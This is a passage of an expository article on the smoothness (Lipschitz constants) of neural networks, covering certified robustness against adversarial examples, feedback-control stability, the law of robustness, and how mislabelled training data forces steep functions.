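# Training neural networks to be smooth at small scales, and what noisy data does to them

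## What smoothness means for a network, and what control needs from it

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, which are set during training by fitting the function to examples. An image classifier takes the pixel values of a photograph and returns a score for each class of object. Its decision is the class with the highest score. A classifier can get nearly every new photograph right and still switch its decision when a photograph changes by less than the eye can detect.

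In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) tested a ResNet-56, a common classifier with 56 layers, on one picture from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The margin, which is the score of the chosen class minus the next highest score, was 10.2. When they changed the picture in the direction that shrinks the margin fastest, the margin reached zero at a distance of about 0.07. This is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. If each runs from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.07 is equivalent to shifting about 320 of them by one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

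An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, in a chosen direction, so that the network makes a mistake. Such inputs take little computation to find, but random disturbances of the same size seldom produce them, so a test on ordinary noisy data can miss the weakness.

### Measuring steepness

Regularity is the general name for how slowly a function's output changes as its input changes, and the usual measure of it is the Lipschitz constant. Take any two inputs x and y, and divide the distance between the outputs by the distance between the inputs. The Lipschitz constant L is the largest value this ratio can reach over all pairs, so that

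‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖ for every x and y.

A function with a low Lipschitz constant L is smooth. A 1-Lipschitz network has layers designed so that L cannot exceed 1, which means its output can never change by more than its input does. Ordinary training does not limit L, and mislabelled examples can raise it.

The local Lipschitz constant is the same ratio taken only over inputs near a given point. It can be much smaller than the global constant, since a function may be flat almost everywhere but steep along one narrow strip, which alone determines the global constant. Adversarial examples depend on the function's behaviour at small scales, meaning under input changes much smaller than the usual distance between training examples.

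At any point where a network has a slope, its Jacobian is the matrix of the slopes of every output with respect to every input. For a very small step, the change in output is the Jacobian multiplied by the step. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and the network's Lipschitz constant is also the largest spectral norm of its Jacobian at any point.

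For example, the matrix A with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends the vector (1, 1) to (3, 3), which is three times as long, and sends (1, −1) to itself. Every other vector in the plane is a combination of these two perpendicular vectors, so A stretches no vector by more than a factor of 3, and its spectral norm is 3.

A typical network alternates matrices like A with simple non-linear steps called activation functions. The most common, ReLU, replaces negative numbers by zero and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. (Some constants in the literature were too high: Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, correct the sigmoid function from 1 to 1/4 and softmax from 1 to 1/2. An error in that direction loosens a proof without breaking it.)

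If the first layer has Lipschitz constant L₁ and the second L₂, an input change of size δ becomes at most L₁δ after the first layer and at most L₂L₁δ after the second. Repeating this through the last layer shows that the constant of the whole network is at most the product of the spectral norms of its matrices. This proven upper limit is called a Lipschitz bound. The argument works only if every layer has a finite constant, and the standard attention layer of language models does not.

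The product bound is easy to compute and always valid, but it is usually far too high. Let B have the rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2). Its spectral norm is also 3, but it stretches (1, −1) and leaves (1, 1) unchanged, the reverse of A. Applying A and then B makes every vector exactly three times as long, while the product bound is 9. The bound is exact only if the vector each matrix stretches most comes out in the direction that the next matrix stretches most.

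Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, found that in trained networks these directions tend not to line up, and that the errors multiply with depth. They fitted small networks to data with two input dimensions, so that they could search for the steepest point on a fine grid. With four layers, the grid search gave 6.56 and the product gave 33. With ten layers, the grid search gave 17.1 and the product gave 19,248. Their refined method, which treats neighbouring layers in pairs, lowered the ten-layer bound only to 2,463. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, report that for a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the product exceeded the steepest slope they measured by about 40 orders of magnitude.

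### Why nobody simply computes the constant

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Each unit is either on or off at a given input, and each pattern of on and off units gives one linear piece with its own Jacobian. The network's Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm among these Jacobians. It is hard to find by checking every piece, because with d inputs and ℓ layers of up to n units, the number of pieces can grow like n to the power (ℓ − 1)d.

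Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard even for two layers, so no fast method can always work unless P equals NP. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, showed that it is hard even to approximate the constant within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the input dimension. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, extended the two-layer result to every p-norm, a family of distance measures that includes Euclidean distance, and found that approximation is also NP-hard from three layers on. They also argued that searching all the pieces is essentially the best possible method. Unlike the NP-hardness results, that claim rests on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and Computational Complexity's *The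 Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the refutation of that hypothesis.

These results describe the worst case, and particular networks can be easier to bound tightly. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses convex optimisation to compute bounds nearly equal to the true constant for networks trained to read handwritten digits. For large networks, the practical options are to accept a loose bound or to design the network to keep the bound low.

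### From a margin to a certificate

A Lipschitz bound turns a classifier's margin into a guarantee. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, gave the argument in its now standard form. Let the input change by ε. The vector of scores then moves by at most L‖ε‖ in Euclidean distance. Only two of its entries matter for the margin: the winning score may fall by some amount a, and a rival may rise by some amount b. The margin loses a + b, and the total movement limits the two through a² + b² ≤ (L‖ε‖)². Under that limit the sum is largest when a and b are equal, and it then comes to √2 · L‖ε‖. The decision therefore cannot change as long as

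‖ε‖ < margin / (L√2).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. With a margin of 0.5 and L = 1 it is 0.5/1.414, or about 0.35. With the same margin and L = 10 it is 0.035. (The √2 belongs to Euclidean distance. If distance means the largest change in any single entry, the factor is 2.)

The same formula gives a lower bound on the ResNet-56's Lipschitz constant L. Its margin of 10.2 vanishes within a distance of 0.07, so L must be at least about 103. Brau and colleagues compare it with a 1-Lipschitz network that has a certified radius of about 0.24 on a CIFAR-10 image, which corresponds to a margin of 0.34. This margin is thirty times smaller than the ResNet's, yet the network's decision is guaranteed to hold over more than three times the distance, so a large margin doesn't indicate stability unless L is also known.

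Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated how much each step in the certificate shrinks the certified radius of an ordinary network, and found that nearly all the loss came from the product bound. Using that bound instead of the global constant shrank the radius about 40-fold. Using the global constant instead of the local one shrank it by a further factor of 1.13, and the smallest adversarial change they could find was 1.82 times the radius given by the local constant. When they trained a network to take the product bound into account, the loss from that bound fell to a factor of 1.42.

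### Measured slope, proven bound, certificate

Papers on smoothness report several numbers that look alike and support very different conclusions.

A measured slope is the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian over a sample of inputs. It is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, since the function may be steeper between the samples, but it can be a good estimate. In a toy problem with two inputs, Khromov and Singh measured 135.8 at the training points and 144.2 over a million points across the whole domain, while the product bound was 389.1. They attribute the small gap between the two measurements to the training points lying close to the boundaries between classes, where the function is steepest.

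However, it is worthless as a guarantee, because L is in the denominator, so too low a value makes the radius too large. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) makes this objection to CLEVER, a score that estimates the local constant from sampled slopes. If a rounding step in front of a steep network moves each input to the nearest of 255 levels, the combined function is a staircase. Its slope is zero at practically every point anyone could sample, so CLEVER rates it as extremely robust, even though the network after the rounding step is as steep as before. Replacing the jumps with very narrow ramps gives the function a finite Lipschitz constant, but CLEVER still overestimates its robustness.

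A proven bound such as the layer product holds for all inputs, even if it is loose. A certificate is a proof for one input. It combines the bound with the margin at that input, so the certified radius differs from picture to picture.

Robustness is also different from certifiability. A network trained on heavily altered pictures may be very hard to fool even if nobody can prove it. A linear classifier is easy to certify because a simple formula gives the distance from an input to the decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny.

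A certificate also doesn't show that a decision is correct. If a network confidently labels a cat as a truck, the certificate proves that it will give every nearby picture the same wrong label. A function that returned the same scores for every input would have a Lipschitz constant of 0 and unlimited certified radii, but it would be useless. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and whose labels provably stay the same under any change up to a stated size.

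### What control asks for

Control means keeping a system's behaviour within stated limits when its inputs vary slightly. That can require a decision that holds under small changes, a feedback loop that stays bounded, or a proof that holds for the arithmetic the program actually performs. By itself, the margin certificate meets only the first requirement.

In a feedback loop, the network is a policy, a function from a controller's observations to its actions. Each action affects the machine and therefore the next observation, so an error can grow as it goes around the loop. Suppose a change in the machine's commands changes its sensor readings by at most g times as much, and the policy has Lipschitz constant L. If a disturbance of size d is added to the commands and the readings change by y, with both sizes measured over the whole run, then y ≤ g(Ly + d). When gL is below 1, this gives y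 ≤ gd/(1 − gL), so the disturbance has a limited effect. For example, with g = 0.2 and L = 1, the readings change by at most a quarter of d. With L = 10, gL is 2 and the argument gives no bound, although the loop may still be stable.

Engineers call this a small-gain argument, and current work uses sharper versions of it. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) puts a proven Lipschitz bound for the network into a matrix inequality whose size does not grow with the network's depth. If the inequality has a solution, different runs of the loop are guaranteed to converge and the effect of disturbances is limited. *Neural-ESO* (2026) proves that the error of a learned controller eventually stays within a fixed range if two inequalities hold. A smaller Lipschitz constant makes both easier to satisfy.

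Lowering L has a drawback here too, since a controller sometimes needs to react sharply. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) points out that no single global constant suits every region of the input space, so a global limit can rule out the best policy. A policy can also be made smoother without proving anything about it. According to *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026), earlier work on humanoid robots used Lipschitz constraints mainly to reduce shaking.

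The demand on arithmetic arises because the theorems concern real numbers, while computers round. Even computing the spectral norm can introduce errors. The usual way to compute it, the power method, repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and measures how much its length grows. For the matrix A above, starting from (1, 0), the successive estimates are 2.24, 2.86 and 2.98. They approach the true value of 3 from below, so a program that stops after one step uses too small an L and overstates every radius by a third. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration in which such flaws led a published certifier, the program that issues the certificates, to declare a model robust on 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a distance of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance.

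## Why fitting noisy data forces a steep function

If two inputs are 0.1 apart and have the labels +1 and −1, a function that fits both must change its output by 2 over a distance of 0.1, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 2/0.1 = 20. If they are 0.05 apart, the minimum is 40. This bound holds for any architecture or training method, because it depends only on the data. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) points out that a classifier with zero training error likewise has a large Lipschitz constant near any two training points of different classes that lie very close together.

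A classifier can make the right decisions on two inputs 0.1 apart with scores of +0.01 and −0.01 instead of +1 and −1, which takes a slope of only 0.2. These smaller scores don't make the decisions more stable. The decision still switches somewhere on the line between the two inputs, so at least one of them lies within 0.05 of a switch.

### How far apart the classes are in real datasets

Clean data seldom contains such pairs. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) took four image datasets and measured the distance from each training picture to the nearest one with a different label. Distance here means the largest difference in any single pixel value. They then repeated the measurement with random labels.

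| Dataset | Usual size of an adversarial change | Smallest distance, original labels | Smallest distance, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.125 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet (nine broad classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.000 |

With the original labels, the classes are at least three times as far apart as the changes that researchers usually test. Yang and colleagues proved that a classifier can be both accurate and smooth when there is such a gap. One such classifier gives each class a score equal to the distance from the input to the nearest member of that class, divided by r, where r is half the smallest distance between classes. It then chooses the class with the lowest score. When the input moves by r, no score can change by more than 1. For a picture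 of a cat, the cat score is 0 and every other score is at least 2. After any move shorter than r, the cat score is still below 1 and the others are still above 1, so the classifier still chooses cat. On CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, so each score has a slope of at most 9.4.

This construction needs the distance to every possible cat, including those outside the training set, so nobody can build it from data. To check that ordinary networks can represent something similar, Yang and colleagues trained a standard network on the CIFAR-10 test pictures as well as the training pictures. It classified 99.99% of the test pictures correctly under attack. Their most robust network trained without the test pictures managed 52%. They attribute the difference to current training methods, but better methods may not always be enough. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for any dataset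 size there are families of two-class problems where a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, yet every learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy.

Near-duplicates with conflicting labels undermine an earlier step in the argument, because they remove the gap between the classes. The SVHN training set contains one picture twice, labelled as a 1 and as a 5, and Restricted ImageNet contains three pictures that are each labelled once as a cat and once as a dog. No function can fit both labels when the pictures are identical, since r is 0, but a function with the slope of the opening example can fit both when the pictures differ slightly. Yang and colleagues excluded these pictures and a few other noisy ones when calculating their minimum distances. That is reasonable for deciding whether a good classifier exists, but training on these pictures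 still pushes the network to fit them.

Random labels create many more conflicts. On SVHN they cut the smallest distance between differently labelled pictures from 0.094 to 0.012, which raises the minimum slope needed to fit labels of ±1 from 21 to 167. The average distance from a picture to its nearest differently labelled neighbour only falls from 0.264 to 0.259. Deleting a small number of pictures would remove the close pairs, but label noise can also force a function to be steep when all the inputs are far apart.

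### The law of robustness

Random inputs in many dimensions are almost never close together. On a sphere of radius 1, n random inputs are all at least 1 apart with high probability, unless n is enormous compared with the dimension d. A fairly flat function can therefore fit any labels. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that such a function needs a great many parameters. Their theorem has four main assumptions.

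The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that every smooth function of them stays close to its average. Precisely, there is a constant c such that for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L, and every t ≥ 0,

P(|f(x) − average of f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt² / (2cL²)).

With d = 784 and c = 1, a function with L = 1 has at most a 3 in 10 million chance of differing from its average by 0.2 or more. With L = 10, the right-hand side exceeds 1, so the formula doesn't limit how often the function differs by that much. Suitably scaled Gaussian inputs satisfy isoperimetry, as do inputs spread evenly over a sphere or a cube. The theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions, such as a mixture with one distribution for each class of object.

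The model must be smoothly parametrised, meaning that a small change in its p weights changes its output only slightly at every input. The weights must also be bounded by a polynomial in n and d. The labels, which lie between −1 and 1, must contain noise. The noise level σ² is the average variance of the label y given the input x. For example, if the true labels are ±1 and each has a 10% chance of being flipped, the average label at an input is +0.8 or −0.8, and σ² is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. A function that returned these averages would have a mean squared error of about 0.36 on the training data. A function must fit some of the flips to get a lower error.

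Under these assumptions the following holds with high probability for every function f in the model class at once. If the mean squared error of f on the training data is at most σ² − ε, then

Lip(f) ≥ constant · (ε/σ) · √(nd/p),

apart from logarithmic factors. With about as many parameters as examples, the minimum is of order √d. It only falls to a constant when p is of order nd, so a smooth fit takes d times as many parameters as a fit of any kind.

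### How the proof works

Suppose first that each label is +1 or −1 at random, with equal probability, and consider a single function f chosen before seeing the data. By isoperimetry, nearly all of f's values are close to its average. The average cannot be close to both +1 and −1, so f takes at least one of these values very rarely, with probability at most about exp(−d/L²), ignoring constants. About half the inputs have that label. Because the labels are independent of the inputs, f fits the data only if all of these inputs happen to fall in the rare region. The probability that f fits all the data is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²), again ignoring constants.

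With N functions to choose from, the chance that at least one fits is at most N times the chance for a single function, or exp(log N − nd/L²). This is negligible unless log N is at least about nd/L², so a fit requires L to be at least about √(nd/log N).

A network has infinitely many possible weight settings, but settings that are close together give almost the same function, so checking a fine grid of them is enough. If each of the p weights has k grid values, then N is k to the power p, and log N is p log k. Smooth parametrisation and bounded weights keep k small enough that log k is only a logarithmic factor. Ignoring that factor and substituting p for log N gives √(nd/p).

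The full proof also covers approximate fits. Let g(x) be the average label at x and let z = y − g(x) be the noise. Expanding the squared error shows that, barring unlikely data, a function f can have mean squared error below σ² − ε on the training set only if it correlates with the noise, with the average of f(x)z at least ε/4. The values of a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L vary by about L/√d, and averaging over n independent noise terms shrinks the correlation by a further factor of √n, so it is typically about L/√(nd). For a smooth function this is far below ε/4, and the counting argument applies as before.

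A given function can fit the labels only by luck because they are noisy. If each label were instead the first coordinate of the input, the function that returns this coordinate would fit any number of examples exactly. That function has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and a linear model with d weights can represent it. Bubeck and Sellke suspect that some version of the law holds without noise, but think a proof would have to consider how learning algorithms behave as well as which functions a network can represent. Even with noisy data, their bound does not apply if training stops once the error reaches the noise level, because the theorem requires the error to fall below that level.

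The limit on the weights is necessary too. Without it, a single parameter could index approximations to all the smooth functions, to any desired accuracy. Bubeck and Sellke used this idea to build a three-layer network that violates the law. For two layers, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj had conjectured that the law holds for weights of any size, in the form √(n/m) for m neurons. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves this up to a logarithmic factor for ReLU and other piecewise linear activations. In a two-layer ReLU network, linear pieces meet at creases, and the slope jumps at each crease by the size of its coefficient. A function with Lipschitz constant L cannot have a jump larger than 2L, so it has an equivalent description with small coefficients, however large the original weights are. The proof can therefore use a grid over these descriptions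 instead of a grid over the weights.

### The bound in numbers

MNIST has n = 60,000 training pictures of d = 784 pixels. With constants and logarithms dropped, a network with p = 1,000,000 parameters that fits noise has a Lipschitz constant of at least √(60,000 × 784 / 1,000,000), or about 6.9. The bound falls to 1 when p reaches about 47 million. These figures assume inputs scaled to a length of about 1. Making every input ten times as long would divide the bound by ten.

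The dropped constants are large. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives a version of the theorem that includes them, with a factor of ε/512 in front and a logarithm of at least 3.9 multiplying p. Even with ε and c both equal to 1, the proven minimum in the example is then below 0.007, which is too small to rule anything out. The law describes how steepness grows with n and d and shrinks with p, but it doesn't give a usable number for a particular network.

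The scaling is close to the best possible. Bubeck and Sellke describe a function that places a smooth bump of width 1 on each training input, with height equal to the input's label. The bumps don't overlap because the inputs are at least 1 apart, so the function fits every label with a constant slope. Storing the inputs and labels takes n(d + 1) numbers, or 47.1 million in the example. Projecting the inputs onto p/n dimensions first saves parameters but multiplies the distances between them by √(p/(nd)), so the bumps have to be steeper by the inverse factor, which matches the law. Such a function is smooth and robust but doesn't generalize, because its output is 0 at any point more than 1 away from all the training inputs, and a new random input almost always is.

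### Other kinds of data

Real pictures may not satisfy isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) drops this assumption and requires only that the inputs lie within a ball of radius 1. The lower bound on steepness then falls by a factor of √d, to √(n/p). In the MNIST example, it is 1 with 60,000 parameters and 0.24 with a million. Wu and colleagues infer that p of order n may be enough for a smooth fit. That is possible, but a weaker lower bound is not evidence that such a small smooth model exists.

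Distributions with somewhat heavier tails than a Gaussian fall between the two cases. Peter showed that the original rate of √(nd/p) still holds for them as long as p times its logarithm is at most about 61n. In larger models the proven bound weakens towards n√d/p, and Peter constructed inputs for which this weakening is unavoidable once the model is extremely large. With constants dropped, the weaker bound falls to 1 at about 1.7 million parameters in the MNIST example. The 47 million figure therefore depends on the shape of the data's tails, which nobody knows for real images.

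Wu and colleagues also proved that any function that fits the data below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least order n^(1/d), regardless of p. This bound also comes from conflicting pairs. A ball in d dimensions has limited room, so among n points some must be within about n^(−1/d) of each other, and noise will give some of these close neighbours different labels. Adding noisy data therefore makes a smooth fit harder, and increasing the model size cannot compensate.

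In high dimensions this effect is tiny. For n = 60,000 and d = 784, n^(1/d) is 1.014, and it would take 10^784 examples to reach 10. If the pictures actually vary in only ten dimensions, n^(1/10) is 3.0. The theorem also includes a constant that divides these figures by several hundred. The result doesn't mean that small datasets are safer. In the same paper, Wu and colleagues show that for some distributions, a learner restricted to smooth functions needs a number of examples exponential in d to predict well.

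### From the training set to new inputs

The law connects the training error to the steepest slope anywhere. Users care about robust generalisation, meaning low error on new inputs after an adversary has altered them. Bubeck and Sellke left the link between the two as an open problem, and More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, made a start on it. Suppose an adversary may move each input by up to ρ. If a function has Lipschitz constant L and a mean squared training error of E, its error on altered training inputs is at most (√E + Lρ)². On new inputs no function can have an average error below σ², because the new labels are noisy too. The gap between test and training error under attack is therefore at least

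σ² − (√E + Lρ)².

With 10% flipped labels, an exact fit and Lρ = 0.1, the formula gives 0.36 − 0.01 = 0.35. A smooth function that has memorised the flips looks robust on the training set but loses that advantage on new data. However, the formula gives 0.36 when ρ is 0, so here it measures ordinary overfitting, which the attack does not increase.

More and colleagues then derived the steepness that such a gap requires. For all smooth functions, their bound matches the n^(1/d) of Wu and colleagues. For only those functions with a small error under attack, the bound also depends on ρ, and for a fixed ρ it levels off at a value of order 1/ρ as n grows. Neither bound contains the number of parameters, so they don't show whether larger networks generalise more robustly.

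The law bounds only the global Lipschitz constant, not the slope near real inputs. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit noisy labels while its average squared slope is exponentially small. For classifiers, the constant can also change without affecting any decision, since multiplying all the scores by 0.001 lowers it a thousandfold. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the constant with the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the decision changes. They proved that for finite families of classifiers, which include any network stored at fixed numerical precision, fitting noise keeps this distance below order √(p/(nd)) in high dimensions, so a large average distance again requires p of order nd. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the distance grew as they made the networks wider.

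### Size is necessary but not sufficient

All these results are lower bounds, so they rule out small smooth models that fit noise but leave open whether training a large model will produce a smooth one. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, found that this depends on the model. They studied two simplified networks and measured sensitivity as the slope at a typical new input, multiplied by the input's length. In a random features model, where the first layer stays at its random starting values and only the last layer learns, sensitivity grows at least as fast as the sixth root of n for a wide class of activations. This lower bound doubles with 64 times as much data, and adding neurons doesn't remove it. The other model approximates a network whose weights stay close to their starting values. If its activation function is symmetric about zero, its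 sensitivity matches the √(nd/p) of the law, so it becomes robust once p is of order nd.

Applying the law to real data requires a value for d. The number of pixels is an upper limit, because natural images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. Bubeck and Sellke looked at earlier experiments on MNIST in which accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. Both parameter counts are far below 47 million, the value of nd when d is the number of pixels. They are closer to the nd of about 1 to 10 million given by an effective dimension between 15 and 150. Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative, and it also depends on equating robust test accuracy with a small Lipschitz constant.

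For ImageNet, the conclusion depends on the choice of d, the effective dimension. Bubeck and Sellke assumed that it was about a hundred times smaller than the 200,000 numbers in a picture, and estimated that a robust network would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The networks then being trained for robustness had at most about a billion, so they suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet because nobody had trained a large enough network. They also cite a published estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's dimension. Multiplying that by 14 million pictures gives 560 million parameters, which existing networks had already reached. Bubeck and Sellke doubt that such estimates apply here, because data confined to a small region behaves under isoperimetry as if it had more dimensions.

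Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, proved that fitting wrong labels exactly creates adversarial examples for any distribution of inputs. Wrong labels placed uniformly at random do nearly as much damage as the same number chosen by an adversary. Mistakes made by human annotators tend to be less harmful than uniform noise, in both their theory and their experiments.

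## Image classifiers trained on wrong labels

### How many labels are wrong

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 12% of the labels are wrong in the ImageNet validation set, the 50,000 photographs on which researchers test classifiers. Seven trained annotators relabeled every picture, with suggestions from AI models. The wrong labels include those on the 3.8% of pictures that show nothing from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A third of the pictures show objects from several classes, although the original dataset gives each picture only one label.

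The error rate depends on who checks the labels. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared this relabelling with an earlier one and got error rates of 11.1% and 15.7%. The two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the pictures. CIFAR-10 has a much lower error rate. About 50 people voted on each of its test pictures, and the most common vote differs from the label for 0.8% of them. All these figures are for test pictures, but a network's steepness depends on its training labels. Volkov and colleagues make no claim about ImageNet's training set.

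Theorems about label noise usually assume uniform noise, where every label has the same chance of being wrong whatever the picture shows, but human mistakes follow patterns. ImageNet's original labels mostly reflect the search term used to find each picture, and many errors involve look-alikes. For example, one photograph of a sidewinder is labeled as a Saharan horned viper, which non-experts can barely tell apart from a sidewinder.

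Networks can learn patterns in wrong labels. EVA-02, the most accurate classifier that Volkov and colleagues tested, was trained on ImageNet's own labels. Their accuracy figures imply that when a picture had a wrong label and a correct one existed, EVA-02 chose the same wrong label at least a third of the time. With uniform noise it would almost never do so, because the wrong label could be any of 999 classes. A network can also fit a mistake shared by a group of similar pictures without learning a steep function, because neighbouring pictures have the same label.

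### How steepness varies with noise and network size

Novak and colleagues (2018) found in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* that networks trained on random labels had larger Jacobians than networks trained on real labels. Later experiments varied the amount of noise and the size of the network together.

Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks, a standard design for images, on CIFAR-10. The networks came in 15 widths, with about 10,000 to 609,000 parameters, and the share of shuffled labels ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. Each network trained for at least 1,000 passes through the data, then continued until its weights had almost stopped changing or it reached 20,000 passes. They measured each trained network's steepest slope at any training picture.

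At every noise level, the measured slope first rose and then fell as the networks became wider. The same happens with correct labels, as these values from single training runs show:

| Width | Parameters | Measured slope, correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9,985 | 148 |
| 7 | 19,271 | 634 |
| 10 | 38,870 | 756 |
| 20 | 153,340 | 172 |
| 30 | 343,410 | 124 |
| 40 | 609,080 | 106 |

The highest value belongs to a network with 38,870 parameters, not far from the number of training pictures, 50,000. A common explanation is that a network of about this size can only just fit all the data, and only in a few ways, while a larger network can fit the same data in many ways, some of them smoother. The test error often follows a similar curve. It falls at first, rises to a peak near this size and then falls again, which researchers call double descent. The law of robustness doesn't predict the rise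 in steepness, since its lower bound only falls as parameters are added.

Khromov and Singh repeated the width experiment on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more classes, and the product bound rose and fell with the measured slope.

Shuffling more labels moved the peak towards wider networks, as expected if memorising random labels takes more parameters. At a fixed width, the slope also rose and then fell as the noise increased. Khromov and Singh explain the fall with a thought experiment. Suppose the labels are +1 or −1 at random and the network is too small to memorise them. The best it can do is return 0 everywhere, a function with slope 0. A low slope on noisy data can therefore mean that the network has failed to fit the labels. The widest networks did fit random labels, and did so more smoothly than narrower ones.

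Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, found the same rise and fall with a different measure. They took the root mean square of the slopes at all training pictures, which is much less sensitive to a few extreme points than the maximum is. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10, with up to 20% of the labels randomised. They used no explicit regularisation, to isolate the effect of network size. The average slope peaked around the smallest width at which the network classified every training picture correctly, and that width increased with more label noise.

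They connected the fall to the kind of weights that training settles on. The first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W, so changing the input by δ changes the product by Wδ. A change to the weights of size at most ‖W‖‖δ‖/‖x‖ can have exactly the same effect. The slope with respect to the input is therefore at most ‖W‖/‖x‖ times the slope with respect to the weights. For given sizes of W and x, a network whose output barely changes when its weights change slightly must also be smooth in its inputs.

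Gamba and colleagues also measured how sharply the training loss curves around the final weights. This curvature peaked near the same network width as the slope, then fell as width increased. This supports their account, but the inequality only gives an upper limit on the slope, and a correlation across widths doesn't show that a flatter loss causes a smoother function.

### Fitting wrong labels and staying accurate

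A function can fit wrong labels and still be right about nearly all new inputs if it confines each error to a tiny region. Suppose the inputs are 1,000 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. The correct label is always −1, but 100 of the points, chosen at random, have the label +1. A function can return −1 everywhere except near these 100 points, where it rises to +1 in a triangular spike that extends a distance r on each side.

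With r = 0.0005, the sides of the spikes have a slope of 2/0.0005 = 4,000, and the spikes cover 10% of the interval. With r = 0.000005, they cover only 0.1%, but the slope is 400,000. In this example, reducing r lowers the test error but makes the function steeper.

Overfitting is called benign when a model fits noisy training data but its predictions on new data still approach the best possible as the dataset grows. Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Mind the spikes* that benign overfitting in a fixed number of dimensions requires large derivatives. Their theorem concerns regression, where the labels are numbers with random noise of variance σ². It applies to kernel methods, which predict from the similarity between a new input and the training examples. Very wide networks behave much like kernel methods if their weights stay close to their starting values.

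The theorem has two conditions. The function's training error must be below σ² by a fixed fraction, so that it has fitted some of the noise. Its norm, which measures the size of its derivatives, must be at most a constant times the smallest norm with which the method could fit the data exactly. The error on new inputs then exceeds the best possible error by at least a constant times σ², however large the dataset.

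The reason is the same one that makes the wider spikes harmful in the example. With n examples, each noisy label disturbs the function over a region of volume about 1/n. There are about n such regions, so together they cover a fixed share of the space. In the example, spikes that reach halfway to the next training point cover 10% of the interval whether there are 1,000 points or a million. As points are added, the total shrinks only if the spikes narrow faster than the gaps between points.

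Haas and colleagues proved that very wide ReLU networks, in the regime where they act like kernel methods, do not overfit benignly when the input dimension is fixed. After the researchers added a tiny, rapidly oscillating sine wave to the activation function, networks fitted noisy labels on small, low-dimensional datasets and still predicted well without other regularization. When the researchers put the trained weights into a plain ReLU network, the spikes that had fitted the noise disappeared and the smooth part of the function remained.

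The volume argument is weaker in many dimensions. Halving the radius of a ball in 784 dimensions divides its volume by 2^784, so even a fairly wide bump around a training point takes up almost none of the space. Whether this applies to photographs depends on how many dimensions they actually vary in, an uncertainty that also affects the law of robustness. Classification also tolerates larger errors than regression, because a score can be far from its ideal value without changing the decision. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an accurate image classifier must have extremely narrow spikes.

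### From mislabelled points to adversarial examples

Narrower spikes improve accuracy but give little protection against an attacker. If the attacker in the example can move an input by 0.005, about 65% of inputs have a mislabelled point within reach. This figure is the same for both values of r, because the attacker can move the input to the exact centre of a spike.

Paleka and Sanyal turned this into a theorem for every classifier that fits the training set exactly. The setting has two classes, each training label is wrong with probability η, and an attacker can move an input by up to ρ. The theorem concerns the adversarial risk, the share of new inputs that have a point within ρ where the classifier's decision differs from the input's true class.

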